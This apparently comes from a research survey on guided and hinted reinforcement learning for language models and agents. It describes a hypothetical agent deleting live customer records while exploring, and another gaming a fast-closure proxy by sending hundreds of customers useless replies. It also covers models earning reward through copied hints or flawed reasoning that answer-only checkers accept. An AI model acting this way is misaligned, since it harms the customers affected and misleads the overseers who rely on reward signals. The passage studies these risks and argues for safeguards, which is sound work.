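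*RISE-RL* (2026) reran RuscaRL on writing and chat tasks. The reward dropped abruptly when the criteria were no longer provided, after about 100 steps, and by step 500 it had not returned to its initial level. Some drop is expected because the criteria had helped with the earlier answers, so the result doesn't show that they made the final policy worse. But it does show that high rewards with hints are a poor guide to performance without them. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* reduces hints as the model becomes more likely to solve a problem unaided, instead of following a fixed schedule.

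### Right answers with flawed reasoning

A checker that compares only final answers also accepts bad reasoning when the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that language models often reach the right answer by chance after wrong or useless steps. A guide can make these chance successes much more common.

Suppose a sound method and a flawed shortcut each give the right answer half the time on the training problems, but the shortcut fails on new ones. An unguided model uses the shortcut in 10% of its answers, so 10% of its right answers come from the shortcut. A guide that favours the shortcut could raise both figures to 90%. The checker rewards the two methods equally, so it can't correct the imbalance. An exact importance ratio would restore the original 10% but wouldn't reduce it further.

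Long hints carry a similar risk, because the model can copy a result and invent a justification for it. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the longest hints contained the whole solution and raised the success rate on hard problems from 9% to 79%, but a copied solution is no evidence that the model can solve the problem. The exact ratio would heavily discount such an answer, whereas dropping the hint from both probabilities would give it full credit.

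Scoring each step doesn't necessarily help either. Zhang and colleagues' system labels a step as correct if it leads to a right answer somewhere in the search tree, so a flawed step that happens to lead to one is also labeled correct. A formal proof checker avoids this by verifying every step, and an expert can read the reasoning in a small sample of answers. Without such a check, the correctness of the final answer is only a proxy for sound reasoning.

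### Harm during data collection

Exploratory actions by robots and software agents can do damage, unlike a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The peg-inserting robot of Vezzani and colleagues, for example, sometimes pushed hard enough to trigger a safety stop. A software agent exploring with access to a live database might delete customer records. The final policy can learn to avoid this if the true reward penalises it, but the records are still lost.

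The policy that collects data can cause harm even when the proxy is kept out of the final policy's objective. For example, a proxy that rewards closing support requests quickly could lead an agent to send hundreds of customers a useless reply. These episodes might even be good training data, since the final policy can learn from them what to avoid. The objective in *Collect & Infer* measures data collection only by its effect on the final policy, so it would not penalize those replies.

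Safeguards therefore have to be in place while the agent collects data. The designer can use a simulator or a copy of the database, block irreversible actions, or require a person to approve them. These limits also reduce coverage, because an agent that can never delete a record during training gets no direct experience of when deletion is right.
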